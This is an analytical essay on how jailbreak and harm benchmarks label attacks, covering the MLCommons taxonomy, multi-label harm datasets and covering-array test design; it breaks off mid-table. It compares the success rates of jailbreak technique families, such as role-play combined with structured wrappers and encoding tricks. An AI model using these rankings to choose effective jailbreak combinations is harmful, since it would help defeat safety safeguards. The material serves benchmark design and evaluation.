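MLCommons has a rule for its jailbreak benchmark that only the main technique in each attack is recorded. A similar rule would discard 44% of the category entries in the Italian data from Giarrusso and colleagues. A team could still reasonably choose to record only the main technique, because listing every one takes people a long time and models do it badly.

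### How MLCommons places an attack

In February 2026, Maple and colleagues published a taxonomy of attacks that fit in a single message. They sorted the attacks by how the attacker changes the prompt, regardless of the intended harm. The taxonomy has four families, divided into eight categories and then into seventeen "leaves", the most specific labels.

| Family | What the attacker changes | Categories |
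|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The wording or spelling, but not the meaning | One-off edits; edits designed for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | The way the text is represented | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas (structured formats around the request) |
| Overt carriers | The model's stated role or rules | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of the prompt's parts | Deceptive framing; assembly from fragments |

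An annotator answers one question at each split. For perturbation, the first question is whether the attacker edited one particular prompt or designed a change to reuse on many. If the attacker edited one prompt, the next question is whether the edit altered characters or whole phrases, and the answer determines the leaf.

An attack that combines several techniques could fit several leaves of the taxonomy, so annotators choose the leaf for the dominant mechanism. When no mechanism clearly dominates, the taxonomy has no place for the prompt. Maple and colleagues leave such prompts to a later version and list "emerging compound attacks" under future work. Their "composite" group covers prompts that depend on the order of their parts, such as harmless text followed by a harmful request.

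If a taxonomy labels each attack by its main technique and excludes attacks without one, a story with a little encoded text counts as role-play, but an even mix of role-play and encoding is left out. The rule therefore affects which attacks a benchmark contains as well as how it labels them.

Every attack the team collected ended up at exactly one leaf because they kept revising the tree until that was true. When an attack fitted two leaves, they tightened the definitions, and if that failed they split or merged categories. The result therefore isn't evidence that most attacks use one technique. Their rules for when to stop allowed an attack to have several labels in a branch designed for multiple labels, but the benchmark gives each attack only one.

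### The case for one label

MLCommons wants two organisations that label the same prompt to reach the same answer. Otherwise, a category's success rate depends partly on who did the labelling. Listing every technique in a prompt gives annotators more chances to disagree than choosing one label. If an annotator made a separate yes-or-no decision about each of the seventeen leaves, with 95% accuracy and independent errors, the whole list would be right only 42% of the time.

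The benchmark provides some evidence that reviewers agree less on more detailed labels, although these labels were for answers rather than attacks. When nine reviewers rated 40 answers, their reliability score was 0.88 for whether an answer was unsafe, but only 0.54 for how far it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for how much it helped someone carry out that behaviour.

One label per attack also prevents double counting, so the category totals add up to the number of attacks. If attacks could have several labels, a single prompt that used one technique from each of the eight categories would count as covering all eight and inflate the coverage claim.

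Another reason is to keep results comparable over time. Maple and colleagues want to add leaves for new attacks without reclassifying old attacks, so that a category's success rate doesn't change just because its definition did.

These are good reasons for the rule, but it only partly achieves its aims, because deciding which technique dominates is itself a judgement. Two annotators could agree that a prompt contains role-play and a wrapper and still choose different main labels. Leaving out prompts with no dominant technique reduces this problem, but those prompts then go untested.

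Consistent labels are also not enough to make benchmark releases comparable. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller increase as progress in safety, because the models, seed prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

### What the category rates can support

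The main result of version 1.0, a rise in unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, doesn't depend on technique labels, but the results by category do. Role-play and templates had the highest rate, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas at 32.8%. Encoding, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%.

Technique seems to matter more than the kind of harm. Under attack, the rates for the eleven harm categories range from 14.78% to 22.66%, a spread of about 8 points. The spread across techniques is at least 24 points.

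However, each category's rate is based on very few attacks. Without deceptive framing, the results cover eleven of the twelve attacks in seven categories, so at least three categories have only one attack each. At least six of the seventeen leaves have no result. The 35.7% is therefore the average for one or a few role-play attacks, and a different choice of attacks could have given a very different figure.

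The team also tuned the attacks by trying different settings on about 15 development prompts and three models, then keeping those that succeeded most often. Each figure is therefore closer to the strength of a well-prepared attack than a typical one. Even so, testing one setting doesn't reveal everything an attack can do, as Maple and colleagues found with both a cipher-based attack and the PAIR templates described earlier.

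Judge errors are a bigger problem. When the team checked its automatic judge against human labels, the judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged about 37.9% of the benchmark's answers even if all were safe, and more if some were unsafe. But it flagged only 18.65% overall, and only 35.7% even for role-play. It must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than in the human-labelled set, whose answers were probably harder to judge. The judge's error rates on the benchmark are unknown, so nobody can correct the results for them.

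The judge's errors could produce the ranking if they vary by technique. Suppose role-play and encoding each truly succeed 5% of the time, and the judge detects 83.6% of those successes. If it also wrongly flags 33% of safe role-play answers and 10% of safe answers to encoded requests, the measured rates would be about 36% and 14%, close to the published ones. This is an extreme case, but Maple and colleagues acknowledge that errors may differ between attacks. The human-labelled answers also included none from two of the twelve attacks, because the team added those attacks later.

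The low rate for encoding is also ambiguous, because some models may have failed to read the encoded requests. That failure would look like good safety training until a more capable model could read them.

Combinations may explain part of role-play's lead. Role-play templates often have several techniques already combined in them. The three-part prompts in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, for example, worked far better than any of their parts did alone. Under the MLCommons rule, such a prompt would probably be labeled role-play, so the effect of all three parts would be attributed to role-play.

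MLCommons sensibly keeps the identity of its benchmark's attacks secret so that developers can't train their models to resist those particular ones. But this also prevents outsiders from checking how many techniques each attack contains. When an attack produces an invalid prompt, the team replaces that prompt with one from another attack in the same category. A prompt that combines role-play with a wrapper could therefore be replaced by one that uses role-play alone, and the label would stay the same.

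The category rates show that some role-play and wrapper attacks deserve a closer look, but they don't show how dangerous role-play is by itself or that encoding can safely be ignored.

### The same tests, labelled twice

An invented example can show how much information a single label loses. A team sends 200 prompts to a model, using role-play, wrappers and encoding. The same requests all fail when sent without a technique. Role-play is the dominant technique in every prompt that combines techniques.

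| Techniques in the prompt | Prompts | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play only | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Wrapper only | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Encoding only | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Role-play and wrapper | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Role-play and encoding | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All prompts | 200 | 48 | 24% |

The team then counts successes by technique, once with only the dominant label and once with every label:

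| Technique | Dominant label only | Every label |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40 of 120 (33%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |
| Wrapper | 4 of 40 (10%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Encoding | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Column total | 48 of 200 | 76 of 260 |

If each prompt gets only one label, the wrapper count omits half of the prompts that contain a wrapper, including 24 of the 28 that succeeded. Single labels mostly undercount techniques that attackers use in a supporting role. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes jailbreaks as usually built from several techniques and separates those that carry the request from "augmentations" such as an appeal to false authority. An augmentation would rarely be the dominant mechanism, so a single-label count could make it look rare even if most attackers used it.

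When each attack gets one label, role-play also gets credit for successes that depended on the wrapper. Role-play alone succeeds 20% of the time. The rate for the role-play label is 33% only because a third of the prompts under it also contain a wrapper, and those succeed 60% of the time. The single-label results would be the same if all 120 prompts had used role-play alone and 40 had succeeded.

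Giving each attack one label can distort comparisons between releases, which the single label was supposed to protect. Suppose the next release has 80 prompts that combine role-play with a wrapper, up from 40, and everything else stays the same. Role-play's success rate rises from 33% to 40%, even though the model hasn't changed. Maple and colleagues warn that apparent progress can come from a change in the set of attacks, and the same can happen within one of their categories.

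Counting every label overstates the number of successes. The 48 successes become 76 because 28 of them have two labels. Someone who added up the column and divided by the 200 prompts would report a success rate of 38% instead of 24%.

Giving each attack several labels can also make coverage look better than it is. If the team had never tested encoding alone, counting every label would still show 20 encoding prompts, all of which also used role-play. Under single labels, encoding would have no prompts, and the team would correctly conclude that it knew nothing about encoding by itself.

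Both methods can mislead a team that has to choose a defence. Imagine a filter that removes one technique from every prompt and leaves the rest, so that a role-play prompt with a wrapper then succeeds as often as role-play alone:

| Technique removed | Successes with dominant label | Successes with every label | Successes the filter prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| Wrapper | 4 | 28 | 20 |
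| Encoding | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A filter that removes wrappers prevents 20 successful attacks: the 4 that used only a wrapper and 16 of the 24 that combined a wrapper with role-play. A team that gave each attack a single label would expect to prevent only 4 and might not build the filter, while a team that counted every label would expect to prevent 28.

The single label is accurate for encoding. Adding encoding to role-play didn't raise the success rate, so the filter doesn't help with those prompts. Counting every label credits encoding with 4 successes that role-play would have achieved anyway.

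Neither count shows that role-play with a wrapper succeeded 60% of the time, or that the team never tried a wrapper with encoding, so readers can't tell an untested pair from a harmless one.

### Seventeen leaves and 136 pairs

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. Seventeen leaves make 136 pairs and 680 sets of three. A benchmark with one attack for each leaf could cover the whole taxonomy without testing any pairs.

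The published labels don't show how many pairs version 1.0 tested. If each of its twelve attacks uses one technique, it tested none. If each attack combines techniques from three leaves and no pair occurs twice, it tested 36 of the 136 pairs (26%) and 12 of the 680 sets of three (under 2%).

When MLCommons announced the taxonomy, one of its priorities was to implement attacks in every branch. The plans for version 1.1 also include more attacks across all categories. Neither plan mentions testing pairs of techniques, so every individual technique could be tested while almost all pairs remain untested.

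Benchmarks often have large gaps even before anyone counts pairs of techniques. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) built a grid of four targets and six types of technique from 932 security studies and checked six benchmarks against it. The three main benchmarks covered at most 25% of the grid's 24 cells. Each cell needs only one type of technique, so a benchmark could fill all 24 without combining two.

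The number of answers needed is a fair reason not to test everything. Applying one attack from each leaf to all 264 seed prompts on eight models would take 35,904 answers. Doing the same for every pair would take 287,232, eight times as many, even with only one order per pair. Covering arrays can reduce the number by testing several pairs in one prompt. But a team first needs to know which pairs its existing attacks already contain, which single labels don't record.

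### A main label with a full list behind it

A simple compromise is to keep the main label and add a list of every technique in the attack. In the invented example, the 40 prompts with role-play and a wrapper would keep "role-play" as their main label and list both techniques. The team would use the main labels for its headline figures, which would still add up to 200 prompts and 48 successes. It would use the lists to publish a table like the first one in the example, with a row for each exact set of techniques.

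Giving each exact set of techniques its own row is better than counting pairs. A prompt that contains three techniques is counted three times, once for each pair, and a pair may seem effective because of the third technique.

The objection about disagreement between annotators is weakest for a benchmark like this one, because software applies each attack to many seed prompts and experts can label the attack once instead of labelling every prompt. Twelve attacks and seventeen leaves make 204 yes-or-no decisions, few enough for several people to make independently and then discuss. They would still have to check a sample of finished prompts, because one technique can erase another. The objection is much stronger for thousands of prompts written by people, and GPT-5's poor recall on the Italian dialogues suggests that having a model label them wouldn't solve the problem.

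A full list would also let MLCommons include the prompts it now leaves out. When two techniques are equally important, MLCommons could choose the main label by any fixed rule, such as taking the leaf that comes first in the taxonomy. The choice would be arbitrary, but it would lose no information because the list would contain both techniques.

Some projects already use more than one label. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives each attack one label for how it searches for a working prompt and another for how it disguises the request. This way, no one has to decide whether an automated search that produces role-play prompts is mainly search or role-play. But role-play and encoding are both disguises, so when an attack combines them, the labels still record only one.

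0DIN's *Taxonomies Tab* goes further by allowing several labels on each jailbreak report in 0DIN's catalogue. Each label gives a category, a strategy and a specific technique. Users can search by any of them, and 0DIN uses them to chart trends. This shows that several labels are workable in everyday use. However, the scheme doesn't mark a main label, so a chart that counts every label would count some reports more than once.

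MLCommons already uses a similar compromise for answers. Each answer gets a final verdict of safe or unsafe, with separate scores behind it for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and for helping with it. Reviewers agreed less on those scores than on the verdict, but Maple and colleagues keep them because the scores show disagreements that the verdict alone would hide. The same argument supports keeping a list of techniques behind the main label.

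Secrecy limits how much of the list MLCommons could publish. With only twelve attacks, a row for an exact set of techniques might describe a single attack, and developers could train against it. MLCommons could instead publish how many of the 28 category pairs its attacks cover, and give the full lists to the auditors who can already see its confidential records.

Even a full list of techniques wouldn't show which one caused a success. The team in the example could work out the effect of removing wrappers only because it had also tested each technique alone. If a team spread 264 attack prompts evenly over 136 pairs of techniques, each pair would get about two prompts, enough to show which pairs the team has tried but far too few to measure how well any of them works.

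## Prompts and answers that fall under several harm categories

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he hates his neighbour and wants to harm him without getting caught. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts this prompt in three harm categories: hateful or violent content, physical harm, and fraud or deception. The first two clearly fit, but the third is doubtful because wanting to avoid getting caught isn't fraud. Allowing only one category per prompt would leave out a correct label here, though allowing several might add a wrong one.

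Some requests involve two separate harms, such as stealing a person's details and using them to empty a bank account. Others fall under two categories because the definitions overlap. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts by type of cyber-attack and defines phishing as "socially engineered deception", so every phishing prompt also fits its separate category for social engineering.

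### Datasets that allow several categories

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an early multi-label dataset. It paired provocative questions with a language model's answers, and crowdworkers marked each pair with all the harm categories that applied, out of 14. They judged the question and answer together, so a pair with a harmful question counted as safe if the answer removed the risk. The first release had 30,207 pairs, each labeled by one crowdworker. The second had 99,734 pairs, with an average of 3.34 annotations each.

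Some of the 14 categories overlap a good deal. Discrimination and hate speech had a correlation of 0.408, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the two always occur together. At that correlation, if each category applied to 10% of the pairs, about 47% of the pairs in one would also be in the other. Violence also correlated with "non-violent unethical behavior". The two can overlap because the violence category includes incitement and instructions for crimes that need no physical force.

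Crowdworkers agreed on whether a prompt-and-answer pair was safe 81.68% of the time. Two people who each marked 55% of pairs unsafe at random would agree about 51% of the time, so the crowdworkers' agreement was well above chance. The 81.68% figure covers only that judgment and doesn't show how reliably they chose the harm categories.

In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) also let annotators assign several categories, but told them to choose the "minimum set" and avoid overlaps where possible. A question about shipping a bomb undetected still got two labels, illegal weapons and criminal planning. The instruction probably makes overlap look rarer than it would under the BeaverTails rule.

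Ghosh and colleagues used three language models to label the answers in unsafe conversations. The models voted on whether each answer was safe, and the team kept every harm category that any model assigned. Suppose each model independently has a 50% chance of detecting a real second category and a 5% chance of adding a particular wrong one. Keeping every category would record the real one 88% of the time and the wrong one 14% of the time. Requiring at least two models to agree would lower those rates to 50% and less than 1%.

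Kou and colleagues had ten people mark every category that applied to a prompt or answer, from a list of 14 harms and "none of the above", and kept each category that most of the ten had chosen. This gave 24,034 labels for 15,063 items, or 1.60 per item. Keeping one label per item would remove 8,971 labels (37%). The paper's table of dataset sizes lists only 10,000 such items, which would raise the average to 2.40 and the loss to 58%.

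Even this method can miss a category that applies but is easy to overlook. If each of the ten people has a 40% chance of noticing it, at least six will notice it only about 17% of the time.

Kou and colleagues also published how often categories occur together, as the share of items in one category that are also in another. This share depends on which category is the starting point, which a single correlation would not show. If 100 prompts concern child exploitation, 900 concern illegal activity, and 90 concern both, then 90% of the child exploitation prompts also concern illegal activity, while 10% of the illegal activity prompts also concern child exploitation.

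Many newer datasets still give each item only one harm category. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) assigns each image one of 15. *Omni-UBench* (October 2026), a test set for models that screen text, images and other inputs, gives each query a safety verdict and a risk category. Queries whose old category covered several risks were relabelled with a more specific one, but each query still has only one category.

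### Six votes and one label

Hossain and colleagues used the six-model vote described earlier to assign each plain harmful request a single category. A request for a fake delivery notice that installs ransomware, for example, is both phishing and malware, but each model can name only one. If four models choose phishing and two choose malware, the dataset records only phishing.

The same 4–2 vote could arise in other ways:

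| What is true of the request | Votes with one choice each | Recorded label | "Yes" votes on each category separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is both phishing and malware | Phishing 4, malware 2 | Phishing | Phishing 6, malware 6 |
| It is only phishing, and two models made a mistake | Phishing 4, malware 2 | Phishing | Phishing 6, malware 2 |
| It is too vague to classify | Phishing 4, malware 2 | Phishing | Phishing 4, malware 3 |

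The vote counts malware as an error in every row, although all six models gave a correct answer in the first row. Adding more models would make malware more certain to lose. If each model had a 60% chance of choosing phishing and a 40% chance of choosing malware, phishing would win a vote among 101 models about 98% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues combined each of 125 requests with 912 sets of jailbreak techniques, and all 912 resulting prompts have the same label as the original request. If that label leaves out a category, the category is missing from the labels of all 912 prompts. The dataset also keeps the vote counts, so a user can find and check requests for which a second category received many votes.

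The paper's agreement statistics don't identify requests that fall under several harm categories. Hossain and colleagues recorded only whether each vote matched the winning category, so a vote for a second category that also applies counts the same as a mistake. For malware, 61% of votes matched. Some of the other 39% were probably mistakes, since one of the six models had only 270 million parameters and the rest had 7 or 8 billion, but the number can't be determined from the percentage.

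Requiring labellers to agree on a category can also leave an item without one. For *MetaHarm* (2025), experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo labelled YouTube videos. A video that most of them considered harmful got a harm category only if they agreed on which one. If each named a different but correct category, the video would count as harmful but have no category.

### How to tell overlap from ambiguity and mistakes

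Two labellers can disagree because both categories apply, because the item or the definitions are unclear, or because one of them is wrong. The clearest evidence that both categories apply is that one person marks both when free to choose any number. In the first release of BeaverTails, one crowdworker labelled each prompt-answer pair, so two labels on the same pair can't come from a disagreement between people. But the crowdworker may have been wrong, so the best test is to have several people judge each category separately, as in the last column of the table.

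Ambiguity should show up as low confidence, and more context should often resolve it. Ji and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate their confidence from 0 to 3, so readers can check whether the pairs with split votes are also the ones people found difficult. Ghosh and colleagues gave annotators a separate label, "Needs Caution", for cases without enough context to decide. This sensibly keeps uncertainty out of the harm categories, although the team then counted those cases as safe when it trained its models.

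*CourtGuard* (2026) takes the 81.68% agreement in BeaverTails to mean that a fair number of cases are inherently borderline. Some surely are, but careless labelling or unclear instructions would also lower agreement, and the agreement rate alone can't separate these causes. Repeating the task with the same people would help identify careless mistakes, which should change from one round to the next. If clearer definitions removed the disagreement, the categories were the cause.

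High agreement between people can be just as hard to interpret when each person may choose only one category. In Hossain and colleagues' human check, two experts agreed on 97.2% of prompts in the row for USB-based attacks, but the models' label matched neither expert's on any of them. The models may have been wrong, or the experts may have chosen one correct label and the models another, since a request for malware that spreads by USB stick belongs under both malware and USB-based attacks. Asking the experts whether the models' label also applied would show which explanation is right.

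At the other extreme, the experts agreed on only 29.5% of prompts in the social engineering row. That category includes phishing by definition, so some disagreements may have been about how specific the label should be.

Similar wording is weaker evidence that harm categories overlap than shared labels are. Hossain and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.57 between phishing and social engineering, based on how similar the text of the prompts is. The BeaverTails figure is lower, at 0.408, but it measures how often people gave both labels to the same prompt and answer. A request to write a phishing email would have similar text to a request to detect one, even though their purposes differ.

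### Prompts and failures per category

An invented test shows how a lost category changes the results. It has 100 harmful prompts, and the model's unsafe answers count as failures:

| True categories | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy only | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Fraud only | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Privacy and fraud | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Suppose a majority vote assigns all 20 mixed prompts to fraud. Privacy then has 40 prompts and a failure rate of 10%, while fraud has 60 prompts and a rate of 27%. If the mixed prompts keep both labels, each category has 60 prompts and a rate of 27%. A privacy team that saw only the single-label results would greatly underestimate its problem.

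An answer may contain only one of the harms requested, so labelling every harm in the prompts still isn't enough. If only 5 of the 12 unsafe answers to mixed prompts reveal private information, privacy has 9 failures in 60 prompts, or 15%. That is the rate of answers that violate privacy, while the 27% is the rate of unsafe answers of any kind to requests that involve privacy. A team that wants both rates has to label prompts and answers separately.

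Single labels can also make a dataset look more balanced than it is. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) spreads 2,000 harmful requests evenly over 16 safety policies, using some questions reworked from BeaverTails. The spread is even when each request is counted once, but adding second categories would enlarge some groups more than others. When Kou and colleagues relabelled an older dataset, for example, the counts changed most noticeably for violent or hateful content and physical harm.

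A few missing labels can greatly change the results for a small category. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) assigns each of its 200 harmful prompts to one of 14 categories, including 25 to child sexual exploitation and 16 to sex-related crimes. If all 25 also concern sex crimes, the second category should have 41 prompts. Several other categories have only 10 prompts, so two failures give a failure rate of 20%. If three more failures belong in such a category but the dataset counts them elsewhere, the true rate is 5 in 13, or 38%.

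The categories in *The Art of the Jailbreak* vary even more in size. Malware accounts for 57% of the prompts, while password cracking has only 912 prompts, all apparently from one request. A different vote on that request would have emptied the category. The success rates would hardly have changed, because in the paper's breakdown, attacks succeeded 100% of the time in 11 of 13 categories and at least 97% of the time in the other two.

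### How incomplete labels affect a guard model's score

A guard model screens prompts or answers for harmful content and often names the category of harm. If it names a correct category that the dataset didn't record, the answer counts as an error. Kou and colleagues give the example of a prompt about an illegal ring that trades child abuse material. The dataset labels this prompt only as illegal activity, so a guard that also names child exploitation loses points.

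The 100 prompts in the invented test have 120 true labels, but the single-label dataset records 100. The table compares two guards, using precision (the share of the guard's labels that the dataset counts as correct) and recall (the share of the dataset's labels that the guard finds):

| Guard | Precision, single labels | Recall, single labels | Precision, all labels | Recall, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
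| Names every correct category | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Names only the recorded category | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Scoring against single labels ranks the worse guard first. The better guard's score could fall further on real data. Kou and colleagues describe 15,063 items with 24,034 labels in total. If someone kept only one label per item, a guard that found all 24,034 would have a measured precision of only 63%, because the discarded labels would count as false positives.

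A guard limited to one category per prompt can also lose points for correct answers. If it labels half of the mixed prompts as privacy where the dataset records fraud, its accuracy is 90% even though every label is correct. Its score for telling safe from unsafe doesn't change, because either category makes the prompt unsafe. The main results for the guard in *Aegis2.0* are safe-or-unsafe scores, so missing categories affect them little.

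Ghosh and colleagues allowed for overlap between categories by grouping related ones into broader themes. They counted a predicted category as correct if it fell within the same theme as the dataset's label, which gave an accuracy of 92.08% on a test set from OpenAI. This method does not penalize a guard for picking another correct category from the same theme. But it also counts a wrong category as correct if it shares the label's theme, and it still counts a correct second category from a different theme as an error.

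Another option is to treat unrecorded categories as unknown and score only recall. This removes the unfair penalty, but a guard that assigned all 14 categories to every prompt would get a perfect score.

Having people check a sample of the guard's apparent errors is more informative. Suppose a guard assigns 500 category labels that the dataset doesn't record, and reviewers find that 70 of a random 100 are correct. About 350 of the 500 are then probably correct, with a margin of error of about 45. The reviewers shouldn't know which labels came from the guard, since they might accept a plausible suggestion. They should also look for missing categories in some prompts where the guard and the dataset agree, because a harm that both missed wouldn't appear among the apparent errors.

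## Covering arrays and t-way testing in software engineering

Labels can show which combinations a test set contains. Deciding which ones to add is harder, because each factor, meaning anything a tester can vary, multiplies the number of possible tests. Software engineers have the same problem with settings and inputs. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and 34 have about 17 billion. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which gives 10^20 possible settings. Most budgets allow only a few hundred tests.

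Combinatorial testing, or t-way testing, covers every combination of settings within each small group of factors instead of every complete configuration. Suppose a program has 34 on/off switches and fails whenever two particular switches are on. Any test with both on will trigger the failure, whatever the positions of the other 32. Each test contains 561 pairs of switch positions, so a few well-chosen tests can cover every pair. How well this works depends on how many factors it takes to cause a typical failure.

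### How many factors a failure takes

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo read 329 error reports from a large NASA data system that was still in development, and counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. By their method, a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes counts as two. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put the NASA results next to those of five other studies. The percentages are cumulative:

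| System | Source of the failures | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Most factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Products in use | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
| NASA database | Development | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Web browser | Development | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |
| Web server | Development | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| Network protocols | Products in use | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 5 |
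| Aircraft collision-avoidance module | Planted faults | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 5 |

Testing every pair of values would have triggered 53% to 97% of these failures, and testing every combination of three would have triggered 74% to 99%. No failure required more than six factors. NIST's *Our Research Program*, a later summary, gives the same maximum for thousands of failure reports.

One likely reason is that programs base most of their decisions on very few variables. The 2010 guide reports a count of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, of which 74.1% used one variable and 98.2% used three at most. Reaching a fault can take several branches in a row, which may be why most of the systems in the table had more complicated failures than this count alone suggests.

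The evidence has several weaknesses. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the factors. The other 233 may have been harder to describe because their causes were more complicated, in which case the counts for medical devices are too low. The counts for the browser and server reports are probably too high, because the researchers assumed that a condition mattered whenever they were unsure. Some of the failures that seem to need six factors may therefore need fewer. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, an early page with the same data, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

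The studies also include only failures that somebody noticed and reported. A failure that needs eight factors might never have happened during testing, or users might have dismissed it as a random glitch. In the 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove simple faults first and leave complicated ones. The table doesn't settle this, since single factors caused 66% of failures in the medical devices and 17% in the network protocols, although both were in use.

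Even a large sample can't rule out rare failures that involve many factors. None of the failures in the 329 NASA reports involved more than four. If one failure in 110 actually needed five or more, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

### A covering array for four switches

A covering array is a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. It has strength t if, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. Tzanakis (2017), in *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields*, uses the standard notation CA(N; t, k, v) for an array of N tests and k factors with v values each.

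Four on/off switches have 16 possible settings. With 0 for off and 1 for on, these five tests form a covering array of strength 2:

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Switches A and B are both off in test 1, only B is on in test 2, only A is on in test 3, and both are on in tests 4 and 5. These tests cover all four combinations of A and B, and they also cover all four combinations for each of the other five pairs of switches.

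For a test set that isn't a covering array, t-way coverage measures how close it comes:

t-way coverage = (different t-way combinations in the tests) / (all permitted t-way combinations).

Four switches make six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 24. The five tests contain all 24, so their 2-way coverage is 100%. The first three tests alone contain 17, or 71%.

The same five tests cover a smaller share of the three-switch combinations. There are four ways to choose three switches and eight possible settings for each choice, which makes 32 combinations. The tests contain 20 of them, so their 3-way coverage is 62.5%. One missing combination is A on with both B and C off. If the program fails only in that situation, all five tests will pass.

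Some teams use a stricter measure, the share of factor pairs for which every combination of values appears. In an example from the 2010 guide, four tests include 19 of the 24 combinations, but all combinations appear for only two of the six pairs of switches. Coverage is 79% by the first measure and 33% by the stricter one, so a published figure is hard to interpret unless the measure is defined.

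### Mixed values and forbidden combinations

Factors don't all need the same number of values. The guide's main example is a program that has to run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. These make 72 platforms, and ten tests cover every pair. Any such set needs at least nine tests, because the operating systems and databases alone make nine pairs and each test includes only one of them.

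The reduction in tests is greater for larger systems. The guide's Android example has nine settings with three to five values each, which gives 172,800 possible configurations. Covering every pair of values from different settings takes 29 tests, and covering every combination of four takes 625.

Some combinations can't exist. In the platform example, Internet Explorer runs only on Windows, so two of the ten tests are impossible. Deleting them would lose the only test that pairs Red Hat Linux with IPv6, the newer network protocol. A tester therefore has to give the generator (the software that builds the array) a list of forbidden combinations, called constraints, before it starts. Anyone calculating coverage also has to leave the forbidden combinations out of the total.

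The guide's solution contains a mistake that a coverage check would have caught. It gives a revised list of nine tests and says the constraint saved one. However, the list never tests Red Hat Linux with an AMD processor or with the Sybase database, so it covers only 53 of the 55 permitted pairs (96%). Nine tests can't cover all 55, because Windows needs four (one with Internet Explorer for each of the three databases and one with Firefox) and the other two operating systems need three each. Adding a tenth test, of Red Hat Linux with Firefox, an AMD processor and Sybase, covers the two missing pairs.

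Constraints also make the shortest list much harder to find. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, point out that the pairwise problem for on/off factors is easy without constraints but "NP-hard" once some pairs are forbidden. This means that no known method finds the shortest list quickly in every case.

### How a generator builds the array

Many generators produce a list that is short enough but not necessarily the shortest possible. One family of methods builds the array one factor at a time. *IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, extended this approach from pairs to combinations of any size.

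A small example in NIST's *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* has three factors. A and B have two values each, and C has three. The generator begins with the four combinations of A and B, then adds a column for C and chooses values that cover new pairs. This is horizontal growth. It then adds rows for any pairs that are still missing, which is vertical growth:

| Test | A | B | C | When the row appears |
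|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B1 | C1 | Start |
| 2 | A1 | B2 | C2 | Start |
| 3 | A2 | B1 | C3 | Start |
| 4 | A2 | B2 | C1 | Start |
| 5 | A2 | B1 | C2 | Vertical growth |
| 6 | A1 | B2 | C3 | Vertical growth |

After horizontal growth, the first four rows lack four pairs: A2 with C2, B1 with C2, A1 with C3, and B2 with C3. Each of the two new rows covers two of these pairs. A fourth factor, D, would get its own column in the same way. The generator would only need to look for missing pairs that include D, because the existing rows already cover the rest. For strength 3, it would begin with every combination of the first three factors.

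The generator doesn't revise earlier choices, so the array can be longer than necessary. In *Improving IPOG’s Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme*, Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015) reduced the number of tests for many real systems by changing the order in which the generator covers missing combinations.

### Why more factors cost little and higher strength costs a lot

For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed grows roughly in proportion to v^t × log n. The v^t part arises because any t factors have v^t combinations of values, and each test can cover only one of them. An array of strength t therefore needs at least v^t tests.

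The logarithm is easiest to see with on/off factors. Serra and colleagues give a known formula for the largest number of them that N tests can cover in pairs:

C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Five tests can handle four factors, six can handle ten, eight can handle 35 and ten can handle 126. Each factor needs its own pattern of on and off down its column, and each extra test roughly doubles the number of usable patterns.

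The guide reports how many tests NIST's free generator, ACTS, needed for systems of different sizes:

| System | Every pair | Every set of three | Every set of four |
|---|---|---|---|
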